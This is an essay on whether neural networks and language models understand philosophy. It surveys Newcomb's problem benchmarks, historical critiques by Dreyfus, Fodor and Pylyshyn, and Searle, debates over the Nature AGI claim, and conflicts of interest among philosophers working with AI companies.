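# Can Neural Networks Understand Philosophy? The Claims, the Criticism and the Evidence

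## What does it mean to say that a neural network understands philosophy?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether neural networks can understand philosophy. The debate is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can explain Kant, object to an argument about free will or take a side on a paradox, usually fluently and sometimes well. Some people conclude that the models already understand philosophy, or will once developers train them further. Others think these people misunderstand what the models do or what philosophy is. People also disagree about who is qualified to judge, because critics say that many philosophers who write about these systems know too little about how they work.

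### What a language model is

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of the connection between the two units), adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output on. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. When the network processes an example, a formula called the loss function measures how far its output was from the target, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. After millions or billions of these steps, the network does its task well, although nobody has written down rules for how to do it.

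A language model is a neural network first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. For example, after "To be or not to", a model might rate "be" as the most likely next token (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The initial training, called pre-training, often covers trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues a passage plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction.

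Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on sample requests with good replies, and then on human rankings of its own replies, so that it comes to favour the kind people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. This works only in a verifiable domain, where one can check an answer without settling a dispute of opinion. The most advanced models also learn in post-training to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

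The view that language models only imitate their training text is out of date, because they are now also trained on tasks with checkable answers. Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, but these tasks reward a correct result, whether or not the method appears in the training text. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that language models merely predict tokens because they were first trained to do so. This argument overlooks post-training. It also treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does, which is like inferring from natural selection that brains do nothing except reproduce. Models do memorise some text word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce sentences that their training text does not contain.

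A more careful sceptic can still hold that models succeed on problems close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. Millière and Buckner point out that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers. Programs also can't check the answers to most philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, so it is unclear how much of the progress in mathematics carries over to philosophy.

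### Three claims and one example

People tend to use the phrase "understands philosophy" to make three different claims. The first is that a system has philosophical skill, the ability to produce, judge and repair philosophical arguments, whatever goes on inside it. The second is that it has philosophical understanding, a grasp of how claims, reasons and objections depend on one another that carries over to new cases. The third is that it has philosophical knowledge, which also requires true answers to philosophical questions, held for good reasons.

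William Newcomb of the Livermore Laboratory in California devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. Box A is open and holds $1,000. Box B is closed, and a very reliable predictor has already decided what is in it. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The player must decide whether to take only box B or both boxes.

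Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who takes only box B can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while one who takes both can expect $1,000 plus a 1% chance of $1,000,000, or $11,000. This is the argument for taking one box. The argument for taking both is that the player can no longer change what is in box B, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, and recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory also considers what an act indicates, and recommends taking only box B. Functional decision theory also recommends one box, because it tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent. Philosophers remain divided, and in the 2020 edition of PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 who answered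 leaned towards one box, 39% towards two, and 31% gave some other response.

The models are very skilled at problems of this family, in which an agent's choice carries information about what similar agents will do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test called DTBench from such problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of its multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and are not scored because they have no correct answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, got 98% of the 407 right. Most of the questions are original, so it is hard to attribute the result to memorised answers. But the skill is narrow. When Cooper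 and colleagues asked models to rate free-form arguments on philosophy and related subjects, even the best model fell well short of the ceiling that the researchers estimated from agreement among expert raters.

It is harder to say whether the skill reflects understanding, as a small change to the puzzle shows. If the million is replaced with $1,001 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. The reasoning that favoured one box now favours two, unless the predictor's accuracy exceeds roughly 99.95%. In the original puzzle, any accuracy above 50.05% was enough to favour one box. Someone who understands why one-boxers take one box should see that their answer depends on these numbers.

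An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, put both versions to seven leading models. All seven took one box in the original. When the prize shrank, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed with one box on the ground that $1,001 beats $1,000, which justifies the choice only if the predictor almost never errs. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek and got roughly $990 for one box against $1,010 for two, but still recommended one box. The post takes this as a sign that Grok was reasoning from principle. It is at least as plausible that Grok was being inconsistent, since the usual reason for taking one box is that one-boxers can expect to end up richer, and Grok had just calculated that they would not.

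On that reading, the verdict no longer depended on the reasons for it, which is what a lack of understanding would look like. The author ran the test informally, in ordinary chat windows, so it is weak evidence of how often models do this. But it illustrates the kind of question that a high score on DTBench leaves open.

Knowledge raises a different difficulty, because the causes of a model's verdict may be unrelated to whether it is true. In an experiment of August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperated, each gained a point, and if both defected, neither gained anything. If only one defected, it gained two points and the other copy lost one. Training compared each attempt with the average of its group, so a defecting attempt could never score below average, and Kimi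 learned to defect. The training rewarded acting on causal decision theory but gave Kimi no new argument for it. Afterwards, Kimi was also 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when the researchers asked in the abstract.

Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 tries out of 100. This consistency might mean that the models have found the right answer, but it might equally reflect the texts they learned from or the tastes of the people who ranked their replies. A defender of the claim that models understand philosophy can answer that human philosophers also owe some of their views to where they studied, and that such views can still rest on good reasons. That is fair, but the defender still has to show that the models prefer the theory because of good reasons and not just because of their training.

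So a person can accept the 98% figure and still deny that the model understands Newcomb's problem or knows the answer. A person can also accept that the model understands the problem but deny that it knows the answer, perhaps because nobody knows it yet. Most philosophers who answered PhilPeople's question, however, think there is some philosophical knowledge: 56% said there is a lot and 33% said there is a little. When asked about the chief aim of philosophy, with more than one answer allowed, 56% chose understanding and 42% chose truth or knowledge.

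### Now and later

The claim that neural networks understand philosophy now requires different evidence from the claim that they eventually will. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. The essay also gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but it sets no date. A person could accept that estimate and still be unimpressed by current models.

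Denials of understanding divide in the same way. Some rest on failed tests and lapse if later models pass them, while others object to computation as such, whatever the test results. The best-known objection of the second kind is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following a rulebook. In the PhilPeople survey, 67% said that there is no understanding in the room. If they are right for Searle's reasons, more training would not give a neural network understanding. On the related question of consciousness, 3% of the 2020 respondents leaned towards saying that some AI systems of the day were conscious, but 39% leaned towards saying that some future ones would be.

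### Who can judge

People disagree about whether philosophers overreach when they write about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Defenders reply that systems that learn raise real questions about understanding and representation, and that these questions belong to philosophy. This dispute is connected to the one over whether machines understand, because settling that question requires both a theory of understanding and knowledge of the machine.

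Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, show that the answer depends heavily on which theory of understanding we use. Some philosophers take understanding to be a grasp of what an outcome depends on. Others take it to be an ability that holds up in new cases, a grasp of how things connect, or the compression of many cases under one rule. These accounts require different evidence. In Newcomb's problem, to test whether a model grasps what the outcome depends on, we would vary the predictor's accuracy and the prizes. To test whether it grasps how things connect, we would compare its verdict with its answers about games against a copy of itself. A test score does not settle which account to use, and Queloz and Beckmann add that even a score of 95% is compatible with heavy reliance on shortcuts.

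Theory alone can't settle the question either, because an investigator has to know whether the training text included discussions of the puzzle and whether the reasoning a model writes out actually produces its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of such written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. If so, Grok's calculation may not explain why Grok said "one box".

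Queloz and Beckmann sort the positions on machine understanding into camps. Anthropomorphisers apply words like "understanding" to language models without reservation. Deflationists hold that statistical or mathematical terms describe the models best and that mental vocabulary is misleading. Indifferentists think the question doesn't matter so long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann want to keep the concept of understanding but rework it for systems in which many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to each answer. Van Duijn and colleagues take a middle position, finding that the models have real conceptual structure but use it unevenly. They also cite a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split roughly evenly over whether learning from text alone could give a model more than a trivial understanding of language.

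## Do philosophers overreach when they write about neural networks?

Critics' oldest complaint is that philosophers judge machines without knowing how they work. Another is that philosophers declare something impossible and engineers then do it. Some critics say that philosophers apply words like "intelligent" and "understands" to machines too freely. More recently, people have begun to worry about philosophers' financial and career interests, because AI companies pay some philosophers and universities advertise many jobs in the philosophy of AI. A philosopher can have one of these faults without the others, so someone who knows the machinery well can still offer a bad proof of impossibility, and a paid consultant can be right.

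### Dreyfus and Papert

The best-known case is Hubert Dreyfus's attack on early AI. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. In 1964 he gave a talk on AI at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and turned it into a report.

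AI then mostly meant symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols and the program searches through the possibilities the rules allow. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that people have abilities no such program could have. They can keep possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness without examining each one, pick out what is essential in a problem, and leave an ambiguity unresolved until a decision depends on it. In his example of betting on a horse, the horse's age, jockey and past form are usually enough to go on, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it left them out, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

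Dreyfus concluded that programs could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as checkers and elementary logic. He expected them to make little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess and go, and none on open-ended activities, such as translating ordinary language, solving riddles or recognising distorted patterns. He thought AI had almost reached its limit, writing that "the boundary is near". But he restricted this claim to digital computers and allowed that an entirely different kind of machine, more like the brain, might do better.

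Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He said of Dreyfus that "his facts are almost always wrong", and gave many examples. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by reading the whole list, although programmers already had much faster methods. He also wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". At Papert's figure of about seven legal moves per position, that is roughly 80 million billion sequences, and a computer examining a million per second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Huston Smith, a colleague at MIT, repeated the checkers claim in a manuscript of his own. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play a new one by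 Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost.

Papert's more important objection was to the way Dreyfus reasoned. When one algorithm failed at a task, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could do it. He also never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Later events have supported Papert's point about capacity, since much of the progress of neural networks came from running them on far bigger computers.

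But Dreyfus was right about much of this. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus said that the programs were nowhere near this, and it took until 1997 for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the reigning champion in a match. He was also right that fluent translation and recognising objects in photographs would take more than explicit rules. But he was wrong to think that the limit lay in digital computers themselves, since ordinary ones now do all the things he called intractable.

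A defender of Dreyfus can say that neural networks work the way he suggested, because they do not follow rules that a programmer wrote out. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components would have no easily described function. This is a fair description of a neural network. But Shannon and Dreyfus expected a new type of computer, and neural networks turned out to be programs that run on the old type. Dreyfus had mistaken the limits of one way of programming for the limits of the machine. People who now cite him as a prophet tend to leave out this mistake. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares the tone of this revival to that of a conspiracy theory.

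Papert, despite his technical knowledge, also misjudged neural networks. In the same memo he dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from "randomly connected" or "self-organizing" machines. He thought it would come from a large store of knowledge and well-defined operations on that knowledge. Neural networks begin with random weights and organise themselves through training, and they succeeded where hand-built stores of knowledge stalled. Dreyfus was more sympathetic to networks. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart in the 1980s, traced AI back to two opposed visions from the early 1950s and argued that the one based on networks deserved another chance.

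### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

The most influential philosophical argument against neural networks came from people who understood them, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist and computer scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) responded to psychologists who had begun to use networks as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism.

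1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of the mind should explain why this is so, and not merely allow for it.
3. The classical theory explains it. Suppose thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. Then a mind that can put together one of these thoughts has everything it needs for the other.
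4. A neural network consists of units that excite or inhibit one another. Nothing in this design links the unit for one thought to the unit for the other, so it would be just as easy to build a network that has only one of them.
5. A network will therefore be systematic only if it happens to implement a classical system. In that case the classical theory explains the thinking, and the network is just the hardware.

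The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky attacked the fourth step by showing how a network could store structure without a separate unit for each thought. In his scheme, each person and each role has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a person's list by every number in a role's list, an operation written ⊗, produces a grid. "John loves the girl" becomes John⊗lover + girl⊗beloved, and "the girl loves John" becomes girl⊗lover + John⊗beloved. The two totals differ even though they are built from the same lists, and multiplying either total by the "lover" list recovers the person doing the loving. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that John and the girl are not really parts of the total, as words are parts of a sentence, so they cannot have any causal effect. They added that a network need not use such a code.

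For a long time experiments favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands like "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks learned "jump" on its own and were trained on the few other verbs, such as "walk" and "run", combined with "twice", but they almost never got "jump twice" right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a network that could combine familiar words in new ways like this. It had a standard design, but they trained it on a long series of small invented languages, so it had to keep working out new words and rules from a few examples. On new problems of this kind it matched people, who got about four in five right. It still failed when the answer had to be longer than any in its training.

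These results support part of the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's design alone does not guarantee systematic thought, since the outcome depended on the training. But they were too quick to assume that only a classical design could explain systematic thought. Training that rewards systematic answers is also an explanation, just as natural selection explains why nearly all birds have working wings. Their last step is harder to test, because they can always say that a trained network that turns out to be systematic must have built a classical system inside itself. Researchers have to look at what the network represents to find out whether it did.

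Large language models can be systematic in one setting and not in another. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of celebrities. It could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, usually could not name her son. When a fact of this kind was in the prompt, models had no trouble reversing it. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant something slightly different by systematicity, since their claim was about which thoughts a mind can have, not which facts it can recall. Human recall can also depend on direction, as people find it much harder to recite the alphabet backwards.

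### A mathematical case against machine intelligence

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician who has built commercial AI systems, and the philosopher Barry Smith went further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), where they argued on mathematical grounds that no machine will ever match human intelligence. Any AI is software, so it must run on a mathematical model that a computer can evaluate. But human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body, whose parts and interactions keep changing with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody has, or can expect to find, mathematics that adequately models such a system. In their view, learning from examples doesn't help, because a sample of the system's past behaviour is not representative of what it will do next. They conclude that engineers can build useful tools for narrow tasks but never general intelligence.

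Much of this is sound as a description of complex systems. Nobody can predict a person's life from equations, and a network trained on old data does get worse as the world changes. But this doesn't establish the claimed limits on machines, because a machine doesn't have to model people to match what they achieve at a task, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to model a bird to fly. Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that a machine can match human performance only by modelling the human system that produces it, and the success of language models is strong evidence against that.

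They also predicted, in *There Is No General AI* (2019), that a computer could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master the variety of human dialogue, and that nobody knows how to give a machine a human-like personality. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular kind of person, and much less often without that instruction.

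A defender of Landgrebe and Smith could object that five minutes is too short and ask for five weeks. But their argument was about the variety of ordinary dialogue, and five minutes with a stranger contains plenty of that. By 2026 language models held long conversations on almost any subject and wrote working software from loose descriptions. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that the models have no will of their own, which is part of what they mean by intelligence. But that is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and the mathematics does not establish it.

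### The opposite complaint

Other critics have said that philosophers do too little with AI. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had taken up AI research, warned that within a few years, colleagues who did not know the field's main developments could fairly be accused of "professional incompetence". He compared teaching the philosophy of mind or language without AI to teaching physics without quantum theory. Sloman meant mostly symbolic AI, so philosophers who took his advice would have studied methods that neural networks later overtook. Perhaps they would also have picked up the useful habit of asking how a mind might carry out what a theory says it does.

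Most philosophers did not take the advice. Some did, such as Paul Churchland, who based a theory of knowledge on neural networks, but interest faded in the 1990s. In his survey article *Deep Learning*, Buckner called it "astounding" that mainstream philosophy journals had published almost nothing on deep learning as of 2018, years after it had become the leading method in AI. He also complained that philosophers who did mention neural networks recycled debates from the 1980s and 1990s.

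The details had changed a good deal since then. The earlier networks had three or four layers and one kind of unit, and each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer. The image-recognition networks that Buckner describes have from five to more than 250 layers and several kinds of unit. Some units act as filters that respond to a feature, such as a vertical line, in one small patch of the image. Others take the outputs of several filters and pass on only the largest, which indicates that there is a line but not its exact position or tilt. Later layers combine lines into angles and angles into shapes. Because later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones, a deep network can be exponentially more efficient at some tasks than a shallow one with the same number of units.

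Buckner thinks this bears on an old philosophical question. Empiricists such as John Locke held that people get general ideas, such as the idea of a triangle, from experience of particular things. Critics asked how, since the idea has to cover triangles of every shape and no single image does. On Buckner's account, networks of this kind show one way to do it. Layer by layer, they discard differences that don't matter, such as size and position, until very different triangles produce similar activity.

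He developed this in his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023) into a defence of what he calls moderate empiricism. On this view, the mind starts with general-purpose faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, but without inborn ideas about particular subjects, such as grammar or physical objects. Buckner pairs these faculties with parts of AI systems and with historical accounts, such as David Hume's account of imagination and William James's account of attention. He argues that AI has advanced as engineers have added such faculties, without needing built-in knowledge of each subject.

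Critics doubt that the evidence favours empiricism. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that DeepMind's game-playing programs learned from nothing, pointing out that their designers had built in a procedure for searching through possible moves. Buckner can accept this, since searching ahead is useful in many subjects and so counts as a general faculty. But if anything an engineer builds in can count as general, it is hard to say what discovery would be evidence against moderate empiricism. Timothy Childers, Juraj Hvorecký and Ondrej Majer reviewed the debate in 2023 and concluded that the state of deep learning did not give empiricists strong encouragement. The way machines learn also may not show how people do. Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so even if they learn grammar with nothing inborn, children might not.

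The book seems well informed about neural networks, but its philosophy is weak on the question of what empiricism rules out.

### Do the models already have human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their main reason, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that when we judge other people's intelligence, we "do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We judge people by what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes the levels of evidence they use. The first is adequate conversation, and the second is expert work,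 such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several subjects. They say the best models meet both. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which they don't require of people.

Many philosophers complained that this sort of claim uses mental words too freely. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that behaviour can't be the test of intelligence. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin argued that when we hear a person talk sensibly, part of our evidence is that we know a human brain produced the words. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone is making convincing fakes.

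Maudlin's example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It shows less about language models, because a table that size would not fit in the universe, and a real system has to produce its answers in some more compact way. Maudlin replied that this is beside the point, and that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His broader point, that it matters how a system produces its answers, is a good reason to study how the models work internally.

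Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in the paper. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, which takes humans as the standard, but it also says that requiring tasks that need a body would be biased towards humans. Counting only tasks done through language and images would fix this, but would make the conclusion less striking. Will Conner, who described himself as no expert, thought the paper dismissed other objections too quickly. To show that intelligence does not require goals of one's own, it compares a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but did nothing on its own initiative. Conner wanted an argument for this claim, since some people think general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations.

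*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, drew 51 replies. They ranged from Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's view that this had been true for more than two years to flat denial. Several people argued that the models only know what comes next in a text, which is a version of the redescription fallacy. Another commenter credits Leiter with a more interesting objection, that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like real judges because they learn from written opinions, and judges often decide for reasons they don't write down. Researchers could test this objection because it identifies a specific ability and a reason why training on text might not supply it.

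Another reply is evidently by Buckner, since it mentions reviews written with Raphaël Millière. He was less confident than the *Nature* authors that the models had reached human level, but thought many of the familiar objections were no longer informative. He suggested looking instead at what a body contributes to learning, at emotional understanding and at the lack of lived experience. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds more fault with the question than with the argument, and objects that the *Nature* authors slip from "general intelligence" to the industry's term "artificial general intelligence".

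Half of these authors work in computer science or linguistics, so if they overreached, it was not because they lacked technical knowledge. The dispute is mostly about what "intelligence" should mean.

### Money and jobs

In July 2026 two philosophers of science published an open letter about ties between philosophers and AI companies. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, explained that they had studied how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries influenced research. A company can influence research without paying for false results, by funding accurate work on topics that suit it, such as the benefits of exercise if it sells soda. The letter, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), asks journals to make authors disclose jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well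 as ties that involve no money, including free access to data or models and close personal relationships with company employees. About 170 people had signed it when O'Connor and Callender's explanation appeared.

Few philosophers objected to disclosure itself. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no problem with disclosure but wanted to know what would come next, since some journals have refused tobacco-funded papers altogether. Callender answered that the letter was a call for transparency, not for a boycott. Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried about the paperwork, such as whether scholars would have to report every conference trip someone else paid for.

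Victor Kumar, the main opponent, accepts in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that readers should know who paid for a paper, because even a sound argument can steer attention away from awkward questions. But he thinks the field leans heavily against AI. Most work in AI ethics is critical of it, he says, partly because journals prefer papers that find a problem, and academics have reason to dislike a technology that writes their students' essays. Callender replied that a handful of industry-funded scientists did great damage in the debate over climate change, even though most research went against them.

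Neither side has much evidence about philosophy itself. Ciurria (2025) argues that corporate donations bias philosophers as small gifts from drug companies bias doctors, but she starts from data about doctors. Kumar does not count the papers he calls negative. It is also unclear which opinions about neural networks an AI company would want to pay for. A company might like to hear that its product is intelligent, but not that the product has interests the law should protect. Kumar suggests that companies may even gain from research on how AI could destroy humanity, because such research makes the technology look powerful.

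Jobs may influence more philosophers than consulting fees do. For *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, searched advertisements on PhilJobs, the main English-language listing for the profession. The share mentioning AI or related terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. He puts the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15%, too little to affect the trend. One commenter advised job seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in their publications so that they could list it as a specialism, and then go back to what they cared about. Leiter, in *the demand for philosophy of ai in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026), expects many weak appointments because few philosophers know the subject well. If he is right, the hiring will make the old complaint about ignorance more common.

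Reports of philosophers leaving for industry seem exaggerated. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of technology, called the departures a "haemorrhaging". In *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), Leiter calls that nonsense because there are still far more philosophers with doctorates than academic jobs.

### Do engineers overreach into philosophy?

Engineers and computer scientists often make philosophical claims with as little preparation. In the 1957 talk that Dreyfus quoted, Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He later wrote in his autobiography that he and his colleagues had solved the mind–body problem, the question of how a physical thing can have a mind, by inventing a program that could think. The program proved theorems in elementary logic, but even if it did reason, that would not explain how matter can feel pain, which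 is a large part of what puzzles philosophers. Buckner noted in his survey article that leading deep learning researchers had claimed that their networks vindicated classical empiricism. He agrees that there is a connection, but he wrote a book to work out which kind of empiricism the networks support.

AI researchers have also used mental words too freely, and some of their colleagues have said so. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of programmers who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believed it understood. He suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone would still be impressed.

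Dreyfus overreached when he saw a method fail and concluded that no machine could do the task. Simon overreached in the opposite direction, concluding from a method's success that he had solved the mind–body problem. Building the machine exposes a mistake like Dreyfus's. Mistakes like Simon's are harder to expose, because no experiment shows directly that a program has failed to solve a philosophical problem.

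Technical training doesn't prevent mistakes of the first kind either. A commenter on Leiter's blog with a doctorate from Edinburgh's AI department and 35 years of related work wondered what the writers of the *Nature* piece were smoking. A follow-up, apparently by the same person, argued from statistics that language models can only fill in gaps between their training examples, and that there was no reason to expect them ever to produce original proofs. The thread already contained a link to a new paper with AI-generated solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper warned that the right expert could easily have solved these problems, but reported that no earlier proof had been found in the literature for some of the solutions.

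## Can a system trained on text understand what it writes?

The commenter on Leiter's blog inferred from how language models work that there are things they can never do. Philosophers and linguists have made more careful arguments of this kind. If any of these arguments is sound, a language model cannot understand philosophy, however good its essays are.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The simplest argument that language models understand nothing is that they only predict the next word. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They say that when asked who first walked on the Moon, a model answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training text. It can write plausible explanations because that text is full of them, but it doesn't check them against the world. They add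 that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

Arguing that a network doesn't understand because it only predicts words is an example of the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner, who introduced the term in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), compared it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. The same reasoning would show that brains can't think because they are only cells firing. Both descriptions are true, but they leave out what the hammers or cells achieve together. Similarly, a network that reliably predicts the next line of a proof must have some method for doing so, and calling it prediction doesn't explain the method.

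The critic therefore has to add the premise that no system that works by predicting words could have the ability in question. A mathematical proof could support this premise, and Millière and Buckner note proven limits on what networks of this design can compute. But a model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. Experiments could also support the premise, for example by showing that a model's answers depend on irrelevant wording, but a later model might pass the same test. Otherwise, the critic needs a theory of what understanding requires that predicting words cannot provide.

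Floridi and colleagues add that the model has no way to check its answers against reality. This is a real deficiency in a program that only continues text. But they set aside models that process images, and they think a model that relies on other systems to check its answers only proves their point. Developers now connect models to search engines and other software, so the argument applies to few of the systems people use. The astrology example is weaker still. A person who had read nothing but astrology would also give astrological answers, and we would call that person misinformed rather than incapable of understanding.

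### The Chinese room

John Searle tried to prove the missing premise for all computer programs with his Chinese room thought experiment. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story. Searle imagined doing the program's job himself in Chinese, following a rulebook written in English and recognising the Chinese symbols only by their shapes. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't know what they meant.

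1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone.
2. Searle could follow any such rules and still not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he thought an artificial machine could understand if it had the brain's causal powers. His argument applies to neural networks even though nobody writes their rules by hand. The rulebook would be a list of weights, and Searle would multiply and add instead of comparing shapes. If the argument works, it works for every subject from arithmetic to ethics.

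According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that Searle must understand whatever a system inside him understands. But people are unaware of how many of the processes inside them work. Your brain estimates how far away a cup is partly from the small difference between the images in your two eyes, even if you don't know the geometry involved. Similarly, if the memorised system understood Chinese, Searle might not know it. He replied that the Chinese part of him would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but this assumes that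 the system doesn't understand Chinese, which is what he was supposed to prove.

The picture of a man sorting symbols also makes the conclusion seem more obvious than it is. A network with 100 billion weights, which is mid-sized by the figures in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, uses each weight about once per token. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to produce one token. Searle could reply that speed is irrelevant to understanding, and he might be right. But his argument relies on our sense of what the man would understand, and we have little sense of what happens in a process that large.

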